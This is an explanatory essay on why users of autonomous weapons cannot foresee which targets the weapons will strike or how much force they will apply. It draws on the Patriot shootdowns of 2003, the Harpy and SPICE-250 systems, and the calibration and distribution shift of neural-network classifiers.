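# Uncertainty over how autonomous weapons select targets and set the level of force

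## What the user of an autonomous weapon does not know at activation

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. After a person launches it or switches it on, readings from its sensors (heat, shape, movement, weight, radar emissions) trigger each strike. Some of these weapons are old and crude. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, counts land mines as autonomous weapons. It also counts close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target to dive into.

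Armed forces have so far used most autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC sees this practice loosening, toward more kinds of target and more offensive use. As it loosens, what the user does not know at activation matters more. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, writes that the user often cannot say which object the weapon will attack, whether it will recognize that object correctly, where and when it will strike, or in some cases why it struck. If the weapon also computed the munition or the number of shots, the user would not know how much force it would use either.

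### Definitions in Washington and Geneva

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs these weapons in the American armed forces, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." This includes weapons that a supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group but a model of tank does not, so an operator who sends a weapon against any tank of a given model in a valley has left the weapon to select the target.

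Target selection covers the steps by which a particular object or person becomes the one attacked. Force level is separate and covers the munition, the aimpoint, the number of shots and any repeat strikes. The US directive's definition of an autonomous weapon does not mention force level, but its definition of an "unintended engagement" includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A weapon that correctly identifies and hits a tank can still fail by that standard if its warhead also brings down the apartment block beside it.

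The other definition comes from a group of governmental experts that works in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The group's chair told the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report includes a working characterization of lethal autonomous weapons. A December 2025 draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. That wording is only a rough guide to the adopted text, since Austria's delegate complained afterwards of fundamental last-minute changes.

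According to a machine-made United Nations transcript that has no official standing, the chair told delegates that the words "is capable of" in the final paragraph govern the whole characterization. He said that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters, and that the group had considered proposals framed in those terms but not adopted them. He also distinguished, much as the Pentagon does, between a specific group that the attackers have chosen and a class of targets from which the system chooses.

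The two texts may differ on intention. The Pentagon treats a homing missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the selected target will be in the seeker's view. Those tactics don't change what the seeker is capable of, so it is unclear how a state applying the chair's reading, which is based on capability, would classify the missile.

The American directive may also change soon. It dates from 2012, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, and the current version from January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. No reissued directive has turned up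 in public. The Pentagon revised its separate targeting doctrine in April, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

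### One attack, stage by stage

Trumbull's article describes a hypothetical drone that helps show the limits of what a user knows at activation. The drone loiters over a chosen area for a set period until it detects an enemy armored vehicle, then dives into the vehicle and detonates. The details below add to his description.

By the time an autonomous weapon is launched, engineers have chosen its sensors and built its recognition software. Someone has set the target profile (the sensed conditions under which the system will apply force) and the confidence threshold (the score a match must reach before the system treats an object as a target). The operator has entered the area and hours of operation.

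In the air, the drone first senses the ground below, using a camera and a heat sensor to record it as numbers. The engineers fixed the resolution, but the weather, the altitude and the flight path determine what the numbers contain. Software then detects objects by separating patches of the image from the background. The engineers set how much contrast a patch needs, but nobody worked out in advance whether a vehicle under a tree at noon would have enough.

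Then the software classifies the object. It compares the patch with the target profile and produces a score, say 0.93 for "armored vehicle". If the threshold is 0.90, the object passes. A human chose the threshold, but the software may be scoring an object that no one on the attacking side has ever seen. If two vehicles pass, the software needs a rule to select one, perhaps the nearer or the higher-scoring. Even when a programmer wrote that rule deliberately, the outcome may depend on which vehicle the drone happened to fly over first.

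In Trumbull's drone, a human mostly chooses the level of force, because the operator can adjust the size of the munition for use in a town. A larger aircraft with several munitions could instead compute which to release, how many, and where on the vehicle to aim them. Humans would then set only a formula or a ceiling, and the user would not know at activation how much force the weapon would use.

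Engineers set the drone's warhead and fuse beforehand, but the harm beyond the target depends on how the guidance software steers, how the target vehicle moves, and who is nearby when the drone strikes. A system with more than one shot may then assess the result. Its software applies a test for destruction that its designers chose in advance, such as a fire or an absence of movement, though a tank that has only stopped can look like one that has been knocked out.

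Trumbull's drone is gone after its first strike, but a reusable system may strike again. It then starts over from the first stage, in a scene its first strike has changed, with smoke, wreckage and possibly rescuers. The user may have capped the number of shots. It is legally unsettled whether such a series is one attack or several. The ICRC considers each engagement of a specific person or object a single, separate attack, even if it involves several shots at once. In its view, each attack begins at activation, because that is the last moment when a human can judge whether the attack is lawful.

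### Four kinds of ignorance

"The user does not know what the weapon will hit" can be true for quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the rule exists but the user cannot read it. An army that buys a loitering munition abroad may never learn its confidence threshold, because the manufacturer treats it as a trade secret. States defend such secrecy. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate in Geneva said that the experts' report does not require anyone to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. A rule can also be unwritten. The software responds in some way when a target is half hidden behind a wall, but no document covers the case because no one thought about it. In principle, disclosure or a careful reading of the code would solve both problems.

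In other cases everyone knows the weapon's rule but not the surroundings in which it will apply. A pressure mine simply explodes under a weight above a certain limit, but the person laying it does not know who will step on it or in which year. The same problem is less obvious with Trumbull's drone. He supposes that tests show it recognizing 99 percent of armored vehicles and mistaking one school bus in ten for an armored vehicle. If it then passed over ten armored vehicles and a hundred school buses, it would match about ten of each, so a given match would be about as likely to be a bus as an armored vehicle. With ten armored vehicles and a single bus in the area, about one match in a hundred would be wrong. The test results are the same in both cases, so the user also needs to know how many vehicles of each kind are in the area.

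A third possibility is that training produced the rule and nobody can put it into words. Image recognition software of this type is usually a neural network, a large set of numerical weights adjusted on example pictures. Even if the developer hands over every weight, the user still won't know why a particular tractor scored 0.93. Publishing the code would settle the trade-secret case but would help very little here. The rule is still fixed if the weights are frozen before launch, so the same picture run through the same software gets the same score.

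That stability disappears when the system behaves randomly or changes in use. A drone might vary its search route at random to avoid air defenses, so even a user who knew where every vehicle in the area was could not tell which one it would reach first. A system that keeps learning after activation is even harder to predict, because the rule that triggers the strike may not be the one its makers tested. The ICRC adds swarms, groups of weapons that react to one another, whose joint behavior a user can forecast only as a probability distribution. The ICRC doubts that a commander could direct such a weapon at a specific target, and concludes that the weapon would probably be unlawful in itself.

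Real systems combine these sources of uncertainty. An imported drone with a trained classifier, flying over a district its user has never surveyed, has three of the four.

### Predictability and understandability

Discussions of this uncertainty often refer to two distinct properties, predictability and understandability. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) writes that an AI system should do what people expect of it (predictability) and should do so for intelligible reasons (understandability).

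A frozen classifier can be predictable without being understandable. If it has correctly identified the same vehicles in ten thousand trials over desert, a user has good reason to expect the same on the next desert flight. But the user can't tell whether that expectation holds in other conditions, such as snow. Snow hardly matters if the software responds to the outline of the hull, but it matters a great deal if the software responds to the contrast between warm metal and sand. The user would need to know why the classifier picks out these vehicles to predict how it will perform in untested conditions.

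Anyone can understand how a landmine works and explain an explosion afterward, but no one can say beforehand who the victim will be. The mine's response to a given weight is almost perfectly predictable, but the course of events in the field is not, because it also depends on what passes over the mine. Claims that a weapon is "predictable" often concern only its response, but a commander needs to be able to predict both.

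### Why advance knowledge matters in law

The law of armed conflict imposes three duties that require some knowledge of the attack. All three are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to the treaty, though Trumbull notes that distinction and proportionality bind it as customary law.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attackers must also take precautions, which include doing everything feasible to verify beforehand that the target is not civilian.

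Another of Trumbull's examples is a weapon that searches a hundred square miles for enemy tanks over 24 hours. The expected harm to civilians may be far greater if it finds a tank driving through a town than if it finds the same tank in an open field amid fighting, where civilians are unlikely to be near. A user who is not watching may not know that the strike will happen in the town. The passage of time also complicates distinction, because a bridge that counts as a military objective at activation, when the enemy is moving supplies over it, may no longer be one by evening. The ICRC infers that users must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, and that they can do so only under tight limits on targets, area and duration. States disagree about whether the law demands that much.

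Users of conventional weapons also face uncertainty. As Trumbull points out, circumstances can change between the launch of a long-range weapon and its detonation, and the law judges combatants on the information reasonably available to them and does not require certainty. But when someone fires a cruise missile at a chosen building, planners can study the building, check who lives next door and pick a suitable warhead. The remaining risk is mainly that something changes during the flight or that the missile misses. The user of a loitering weapon has no particular object to study and must forecast everything in the area that might match the target profile, rightly or wrongly, over hours or days. If the weapon also sets the level of force, the forecast must cover every munition it might use against each match.

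Trumbull's remedies leave much of this ignorance in place and try to keep it from causing harm. He suggests keeping the drone 500 feet from schools, loading a smaller munition in towns, and flying at night, when school buses are empty. The operator still won't know when or where the drone will strike, but Trumbull thinks the operator can then be confident that it will not hit civilian objects or cause excessive harm. That claim seems too strong. The measures address the confusion with school buses because, in the example, a test had already revealed it, and they offer much less protection against a resemblance that no one has tested for.

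## Target selection by programmed rules

A weapon whose rules a person wrote out in full can also attack the wrong thing because of a resemblance nobody foresaw. Its target profile is a test on sensor readings. Anyone with access to the documents can look up which readings will trigger an attack, but not everything in the area that might produce those readings.

### Profiles as tests on sensor readings

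Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, set out a simple model in *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, a computer or a mechanism compares the data with stored conditions, and the weapon applies force if the conditions hold, without a person looking at the data first. A commander therefore chooses what kind of thing the weapon should hit, but not exactly where or when.

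The stored conditions can be very simple. In Article 36's examples, an anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kg and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150 kg. Each profile is a single weight limit, so a cow could set off either mine. Other weapons measure heat patterns (some anti-armor munitions), sound (some torpedoes) or radar signatures (some anti-missile systems).

More elaborate profiles combine several tests. A hypothetical air defense profile might classify an object as a hostile missile if it flies faster than 700 km/h, is descending, is on a course that passes within 5 km of the battery, and does not answer a radio challenge. Each required test shrinks the set of objects that match. If engineers learn of a second, slower type of missile, they can add its speed range as an alternative, which enlarges the set. Engineers can check this logic on paper, but they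 also need to know the local air traffic to tell whether a friendly jet on its way to a nearby runway would pass all four tests.

Some states and engineers have also proposed "unless" rules, under which a weapon attacks a matching object unless it detects, say, an ambulance nearby. Article 36 is skeptical because many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and their markings are not always visible. The exclusion therefore has errors of its own, and a commander must predict how two imperfect profiles will interact. The organization suggests that operators should not count on such exclusions when they estimate civilian harm. It finds the idea more manageable in a controlled setting, such as a ship's gun that stops firing when an aircraft's radar signature is about to cross its line of fire. Another weakness of any "unless" rule is that the weapon attacks if its sensor misses the protected object.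 The fourth test in the invented profile has the same weakness, since a broken radio gives no answer either.

### The Harpy loitering munition

The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries builds to destroy air-defense radars, also follows a written rule, though a longer one. Sari (2026) describes it in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, based on the manufacturer's account. Before launch, the users program a search area. The Harpy flies there, circles, and scans for radar emissions. When it detects one, it compares the signature (the pattern of frequencies and pulses that marks a type of radar) with a stored library of known hostile systems. If the signature matches, the Harpy dives onto the radar and destroys it. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

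The Harpy's users can know which types of radar are in its library, what area it will search, and how large its warhead is. They can also expect it to ignore objects that aren't transmitting. They don't know whether any radar in the area will transmit, which will do so first, when, or what will be next to it. This uncertainty is by design, because the Harpy is sold as a weapon that users can launch without knowing where any radar is. According to one account that Sari cites, it can search for two and a half hours, long enough for a mobile radar to drive from a field into a town. An enemy crew can also survive by switching its radar off in time, so the user cannot tell in advance whether the mission will destroy a radar or only silence it.

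Sari, a professor of international law, places the Harpy at the conservative end of autonomous weapons. The emission that triggers the strike also defines the target category, so the target profile closely matches the kind of object it is meant to identify. He contrasts it with a configuration based on the SPICE-250, a guided munition that relies on learned visual features. His argument is sound for identifying a type of air-defense radar but weaker for identifying an enemy's radar, because a signature identifies the type of equipment and not its owner. Two opposing armies may have bought the same model. A decoy transmitter that copied the pulses closely enough would also match, and the emission carries no information about nearby civilian sites, such as a clinic across the road.

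### How a written rule can still surprise

Under the law of armed conflict, whether an object is a military objective depends on what it contributes to military action and what the attacker would gain by destroying it at that time. No sensor measures either, so the profile uses something measurable in their place, which may not correspond to them. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. If a commander uses it against armored vehicles in an area where civilian trucks are also driving, the trucks match the profile too. If the developers had tested the weapon only against armored vehicles and told the commander that it "targets armored vehicles", the commander would have been misled even though every test result was correct. Article 36 adds that the gap between intent and performance tends to become apparent over time, as the weapon encounters more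 kinds of object.

Sensors also introduce errors. An aircraft at 690 km/h would pass the invented 700 km/h test if the radar overestimated its speed by 3 percent. Rules that make sense separately can also be dangerous in combination. "Treat fast, descending objects that don't answer as missiles" is a reasonable rule for a battery under attack, and so is "fire in self-defense without waiting for headquarters". Together they could lead the battery to fire on a friendly pilot who is descending fast with a broken radio, before anyone outside the battery can stop it.

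Armed forces keep the rules' numerical limits secret because an enemy could otherwise fly just outside them. Operators may know the rule in general terms but not which library, codes or operating mode the system has loaded that day. All of these problems occurred in Iraq in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system. Its radar tracks airborne objects, and its computer classifies them and manages interceptor launches. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three aircrew. People decided to fire in both cases, so Patriot was not operating as an autonomous weapon. Even so, the shootdowns are the best-documented failures of a programmed target profile. The British crew's deaths followed directly from a classification that met every written criterion.

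The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry into the first one. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. It had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet. A Patriot crew on the ground was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, and their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense. The Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

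The computer had classified the Tornado by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the missing reply. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were, in the board's words, "very broad", and a jet descending toward its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Patriot battery could not identify the Tornado through either of its two IFF modes. Patriot could challenge aircraft in Mode 4, which was encrypted, and in Mode 1, which was unencrypted and used by all coalition aircraft in Iraq. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but the Tornado's transponder did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed. Ground crew had found the transponder in order before engine start, and the navigator had set the switches correctly. Some power failures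 triggered no cockpit warning, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. Mode 1 might still have identified the aircraft, but the battery did not have the codes loaded.

The battery was also operating "autonomously", by which the Ministry of Defence means apart from its battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. The board thought this might have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes. It had also deprived the crew of a wider picture of the airspace, which would have made them more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

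The second shootdown came on 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports findings released by U.S. Central Command. Two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier when a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command center, which also labeled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile. The command center ordered two missiles launched, and the pilot was killed.

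The released summary did not explain how anyone had confused a plane's radar profile with that of a faster missile. The agreement between the batteries was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. If two independent observers are each wrong one time in a thousand, both will be wrong roughly one time in a million. But two batteries that run similar software and track the same flight path are not independent, so whatever misled one could easily mislead the other.

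In a third incident, a U.S. aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy missile site. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, at most three aircrew died in the Patriot incidents, all in the two shootdowns.

### Design, doctrine and crews

The official accounts emphasize different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed transponder. The British board counted the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement and firing doctrine. The British account is more persuasive because transponders sometimes fail, and a profile that makes a failed transponder grounds for attack is flawed whether or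 not a failure occurs on a given night.

Several of the faults were in the design, including the broad criteria, a cockpit warning that did not cover every kind of power failure, and IFF equipment with a bad record. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found Patriot's displays and software poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as an example of military accidents that originate earlier, in how armed forces buy systems and develop software.

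Other faults lay in doctrine and planning. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and to recognize generic threats more than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The British board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The rules of engagement did not adequately guard against firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had mislabeled. Planners had set the return routes without accounting for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, so the protocol was a fault of both design and doctrine.

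The Tornado's attackers therefore bear fairly little individual blame. They complied with their rules of engagement, and Central Command found no negligence. Senior officers were nonetheless worried about crews in general. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the general in charge of air defense artillery asked for a review in 2004 because he saw a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation". Crews also had reason to doubt the system. In an account in the AI Incident Database, a reporter who was in a Patriot command post describes false ballistic missile tracks, some from friendly aircraft and some from nothing at all, and a technician from the manufacturer running in to shout "Don't shoot!" This is one witness's recollection, not an official finding. Too little information is public to divide the blame for the F/A-18 shootdown. Central Command disciplined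 no one, although *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news report, says that soldiers violated standard launch procedures.

### The threshold trade-off

If the engineers had written a narrower profile, it would have produced fewer false matches but missed more real missiles. The right balance depends on what is in the sky.

Suppose *M* hostile missiles and *A* friendly flights come within range. If the profile misses a share *m* of the missiles and wrongly matches a share *f* of the flights, it will on average miss *M* × *m* missiles and match *A* × *f* friendly flights. Widening the profile lowers *m* and raises *f*.

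The Defense Science Board supplies real values for *M* and *A*. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The error rates in the table are invented. The broad profile misses 1 percent of missiles and matches one friendly flight in 10,000, while the narrow profile misses 10 percent and matches one in 100,000. The last two rows apply the same profiles to a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the air.

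| Situation | Profile | Missiles missed | Friendly flights matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 missiles, 41,000 flights | Broad | 0.09 | 4.1 |
| 9 missiles, 41,000 flights | Narrow | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| 900 missiles, 410 flights | Broad | 9 | 0.04 |
| 900 missiles, 410 flights | Narrow | 90 | 0.004 |

In the first situation, the narrow profile spares about 3.7 friendly flights and lets through about 0.8 more missiles. It is the better choice unless a missed missile does more than four or five times as much harm as an attack on a friendly aircraft. In the heavy attack, it lets through 81 more missiles and spares almost no friendly flights, so it would be a much worse choice. The error rates are the same in both situations, as with Trumbull's school buses.

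Patriot was designed for something like the heavy attack, but its crews fought in something like the first situation. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, would be an excellent result in most tests. The Defense Science Board points out that with some 60 Patriot units in the field, the units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in total, so even very rare failures could be expected to kill someone.

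Missile defense systems tend to use broad target profiles because one missed missile can kill many people. In 2003 the coalition also feared chemical warheads. An anti-radiation missile threatens the radar and crew that protect everyone nearby. There is very little time to gather more evidence, and designers who don't know which missiles a future enemy will own tend to cover them all. In the past, few other things in a combat zone flew like a missile. The broad approach also had successes. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain interceptions and a probable ninth. However, those successes do little to justify the anti-radiation profile that matched the Tornado, because they involved a different class of missile.

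The trade-off is strict only while the available information stays the same. A working Mode 1 check would have reduced the number of friendly aircraft matched as targets without letting any more missiles through. The safe return corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended would have done the same, provided the enemy could not exploit them. After the inquiry, the head of the RAF's Strike Command asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. Tailoring the criteria to Iraq's known missiles, as the British board wanted, would also have helped, but it might have let through a missile nobody knew Iraq had. The Defense Science Board's main remedy for Patriot itself was more operator control, which uses up some of the minute operators have to decide.

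The board expected later wars to be harder because missiles and aircraft would come at the same time. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gave no cause because the investigation was still under way, so it is not known whether a target profile caused the mistake.

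## Target selection by learned recognition

Engineers can write "faster than 700 km/h" into a target profile, but nobody has written a workable test for "looks like a tank" that holds from every angle, in mud, in snow and under a camouflage net. For camera images, they therefore train a neural network instead of writing a rule. People mark the vehicles in a large set of pictures, and an optimization program adjusts the network until its output agrees with the marks. The resulting target profile has a readable label, such as "armored vehicle", but the sensed conditions that produce the label are spread over the network's weights.

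### From pixels to a match

A camera image reaches the software as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for color, or one per pixel from a heat sensor. The network's first layer slides small grids of weights across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so one grid of weights might give a large sum wherever dark meets light. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results. Together, these layers combine edges into corners and textures, and eventually into patterns common on vehicles.

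The last layers turn these patterns into candidate detections. For each candidate, the network outputs four numbers that fix a box in the image and a raw score for every class in its training. Many networks then convert the raw scores into shares of one with a formula called softmax, in which class *i* with raw score *z* receives

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)).

Suppose a box has raw scores of 4.0 for armored vehicle, 1.2 for truck and 0 for background. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 3.3 and 1, which sum to 58.9, so the armored vehicle class receives 54.6/58.9, or 0.93.

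Several boxes usually overlap on the same vehicle. The software keeps the one with the highest score, drops the rest, and compares that score with the confidence threshold. This box would pass a threshold of 0.90 but not one of 0.95. Some designs also require the match to persist over several frames.

Softmax scores must add up to one across the listed classes, even when an object belongs to none of them. A combine harvester fits none of the three classes in the example, but if it looks a little like an armored vehicle and hardly at all like a truck or an empty field, "armored vehicle" can receive a very high score. The 0.93 is relative to the other classes and does not measure how closely the object resembles a tank. Other detectors score each class separately, so their scores need not add up to one, but an unfamiliar object can still score high.

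### Why nobody can read the rule off the weights

None of the network's millions of weights stands for "has a turret". A weight in an early layer affects the scores of every class, and its effect depends on the thousands of other weights applied to the same pixels. The British board that examined the Tornado shootdown could read Patriot's written criteria and judge them too broad, but a list of weights contains no written criterion for a board to assess.

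Engineers can experiment on the network instead. If they cover the gun barrel in a picture and the score drops from 0.93 to 0.40, they know that the barrel mattered in that picture. But they can't infer from this what will matter in the next one, where the barrel may point away from the camera.

Training also does not favor the features a soldier would use. Any feature that separates the marked vehicles from everything else will reduce the error. If the photographers found most of the tanks on muddy training grounds and most of the trucks on roads, detecting mud can reduce the error as much as detecting turrets. The network may then perform very well in tests on pictures from the same training grounds.

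### What a score of 0.95 means

A score of 0.95 means a 95 percent chance of being right only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that about 95 in 100 of the detections it scores near 0.95 are labeled correctly. Calibration error is the gap between the score and the share of detections that are correct. If 1,000 detections labeled as armored vehicles score about 0.95 and only 800 of them are armored vehicles, the calibration error at that score is 15 percentage points. To get one figure for the whole network, engineers sort detections into bands by score, measure the gap in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more detections.

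Networks are often overconfident because of how they are trained. Even after a network labels nearly all of its training pictures correctly, further training can lower the measured error by pushing scores of 0.95 closer to 1. Engineers can correct much of this overconfidence afterward by rescaling the scores, using pictures the network has not seen to choose the scale.

That correction depends on the mix of objects in those pictures. Suppose half the objects in the test set were armored vehicles, and a score of 0.95 was right 95 times in 100. An armored vehicle was then 19 times as likely as another object to get that score. Suppose the same network is then used over a district with one armored vehicle for every 200 other objects, and every object looks just as it did in the test. The odds that an object with this score is an armored vehicle are now 19 to 200, so the label is right about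 9 times in 100. A commander who sets the threshold at 0.95 could easily assume that 95 percent of strikes will be correct.

### The SPICE-250

Rafael, an Israeli arms company, leaves such settings on its SPICE-250 gliding bomb to its customers. It added learned recognition to the bomb in 2019. According to C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), the bomb carries a 75 kg warhead up to 100 km. It can navigate without GPS by comparing camera images with stored terrain data.

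The pilot selects a type of target and releases the Spice bomb toward the area where such targets should be. FlightGlobal's *Rafael's latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence* describes how the bomb first steers by inertial navigation, which tracks its own movements, then switches to automatic target recognition on approach. The recognition software uses 3D models of the target that users load beforehand. It also has to distinguish a target such as a convoy from other vehicles it has learned to ignore, so its performance depends on which other vehicles its developers thought to include in its training.

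Gideon Weiss, a Rafael marketing executive, told C4ISRNET that the algorithm can work with whatever data it receives, but that recognition becomes more robust as the data become more representative of the target. He said that users define the recognition probabilities, and that their policies and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb should turn to a secondary target. He also said that flight tests had proven the recognition software robust, but the article gives no error rates, though Rafael's customers may have received some. Without error rates, a user who raises the required probability knows that the bomb will attack fewer objects, but not how many of the remaining attacks will be mistaken.

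In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari counts the SPICE-250 among fielded systems. He describes it as recognizing targets by proxy features, visible traits that stand in for the legally relevant ones. He notes that knowing mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher rather than an ice-cream van.

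It is unclear how much the recognition mode has been used. FlightGlobal described the bomb as not yet operational the year after Rafael's tests. *Rafael unveils SPICE 250 ER development*, by Hughes, later reported high-volume production of the standard version for several customers, but this does not show that any of them has relied on automatic recognition in combat. An operator can also use a two-way data link to abort the attack or choose another target until a few seconds before impact. If the link works and the operator is watching, there is a chance to spot the ice-cream van in time.

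### Armored vehicles, school buses and everything else

A user who had the error rates would still need to know what is in the area, as Trumbull's drone and the school buses showed. A real district also contains vans, tractors and delivery trucks. The table applies Trumbull's rates to 10 armored vehicles and 50 buses, adds 2,000 other vehicles with an invented error rate of 0.5 percent, and assumes enough drones to attack every match.

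| Objects met | Number | Share matched | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armored vehicles | 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
| School buses | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Other vehicles | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 |

If only the armored vehicles and the buses were present, the drones would make 14.9 attacks on average, 5 of them on buses, so about a third would be wrong. If the other vehicles were also present, 15 of 24.9 attacks would be wrong, or about 60 percent.

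The same system would have handled 99.3 percent of the 2,060 vehicles correctly. Even at that accuracy, most of the strikes can hit civilian vehicles, because nearly all the correct decisions were decisions not to strike. Accuracy alone therefore does not predict who will be hit. For that, a user needs the counts and a separate error rate for each kind of object.

Most of the wrong attacks hit ordinary vehicles, even though that group has the lowest error rate, which further weakens Trumbull's remedies. If flying at night and keeping away from schools removed every bus, the drones would still attack about 10 other vehicles along with the 9.9 armored ones, so about half of the strikes would be wrong. To reduce the wrong share to a tenth, the error rate for ordinary vehicles would have to fall to about one in 1,800, which engineers would need thousands of trials to confirm.

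If a single drone meets vehicles in random order and explodes on its first match, the same percentages are roughly the chance that its one strike is wrong. The estimate is harder for a drone that circles for hours, because it may pass over the same bus ten times. If each pass carried an independent 10 percent risk of a match, the chance of at least one match would be 65 percent. The passes aren't independent, since the bus and often the light stay the same, so the true figure is probably between 10 and 65 percent. A test that shows the system each bus only once would not measure it.

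### Distribution shift

The discussion so far has assumed that error rates stay fixed and only the mix of objects changes. Usually the images change too, because of the season, the altitude, a new camera or a different style of roof. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which it is used.

Even small differences in data can make a classifier less accurate. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new sets.

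The effect is larger in satellite images. In *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on images from before 2013 to recognize 62 categories of buildings and land use. It was right about 60 percent of the time on other images from those years. On images from 2016 onward, its accuracy fell to 53 percent overall and to about 32 percent in the worst of the world regions compared. These figures don't carry over to tanks, which look much the same on every continent. But a user in the worst region who relied on the overall figure would have badly overestimated the network's accuracy there.

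Background cues are one reason for such drops. Researchers often test radar recognition on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles collected by American government programs in the 1990s. The collectors recorded different vehicle types at different spots, so classifiers can identify a vehicle's type better than chance from the surrounding ground alone. A network that relies on these cues scores well on other MSTAR images but loses that advantage when the vehicle moves to a new location.

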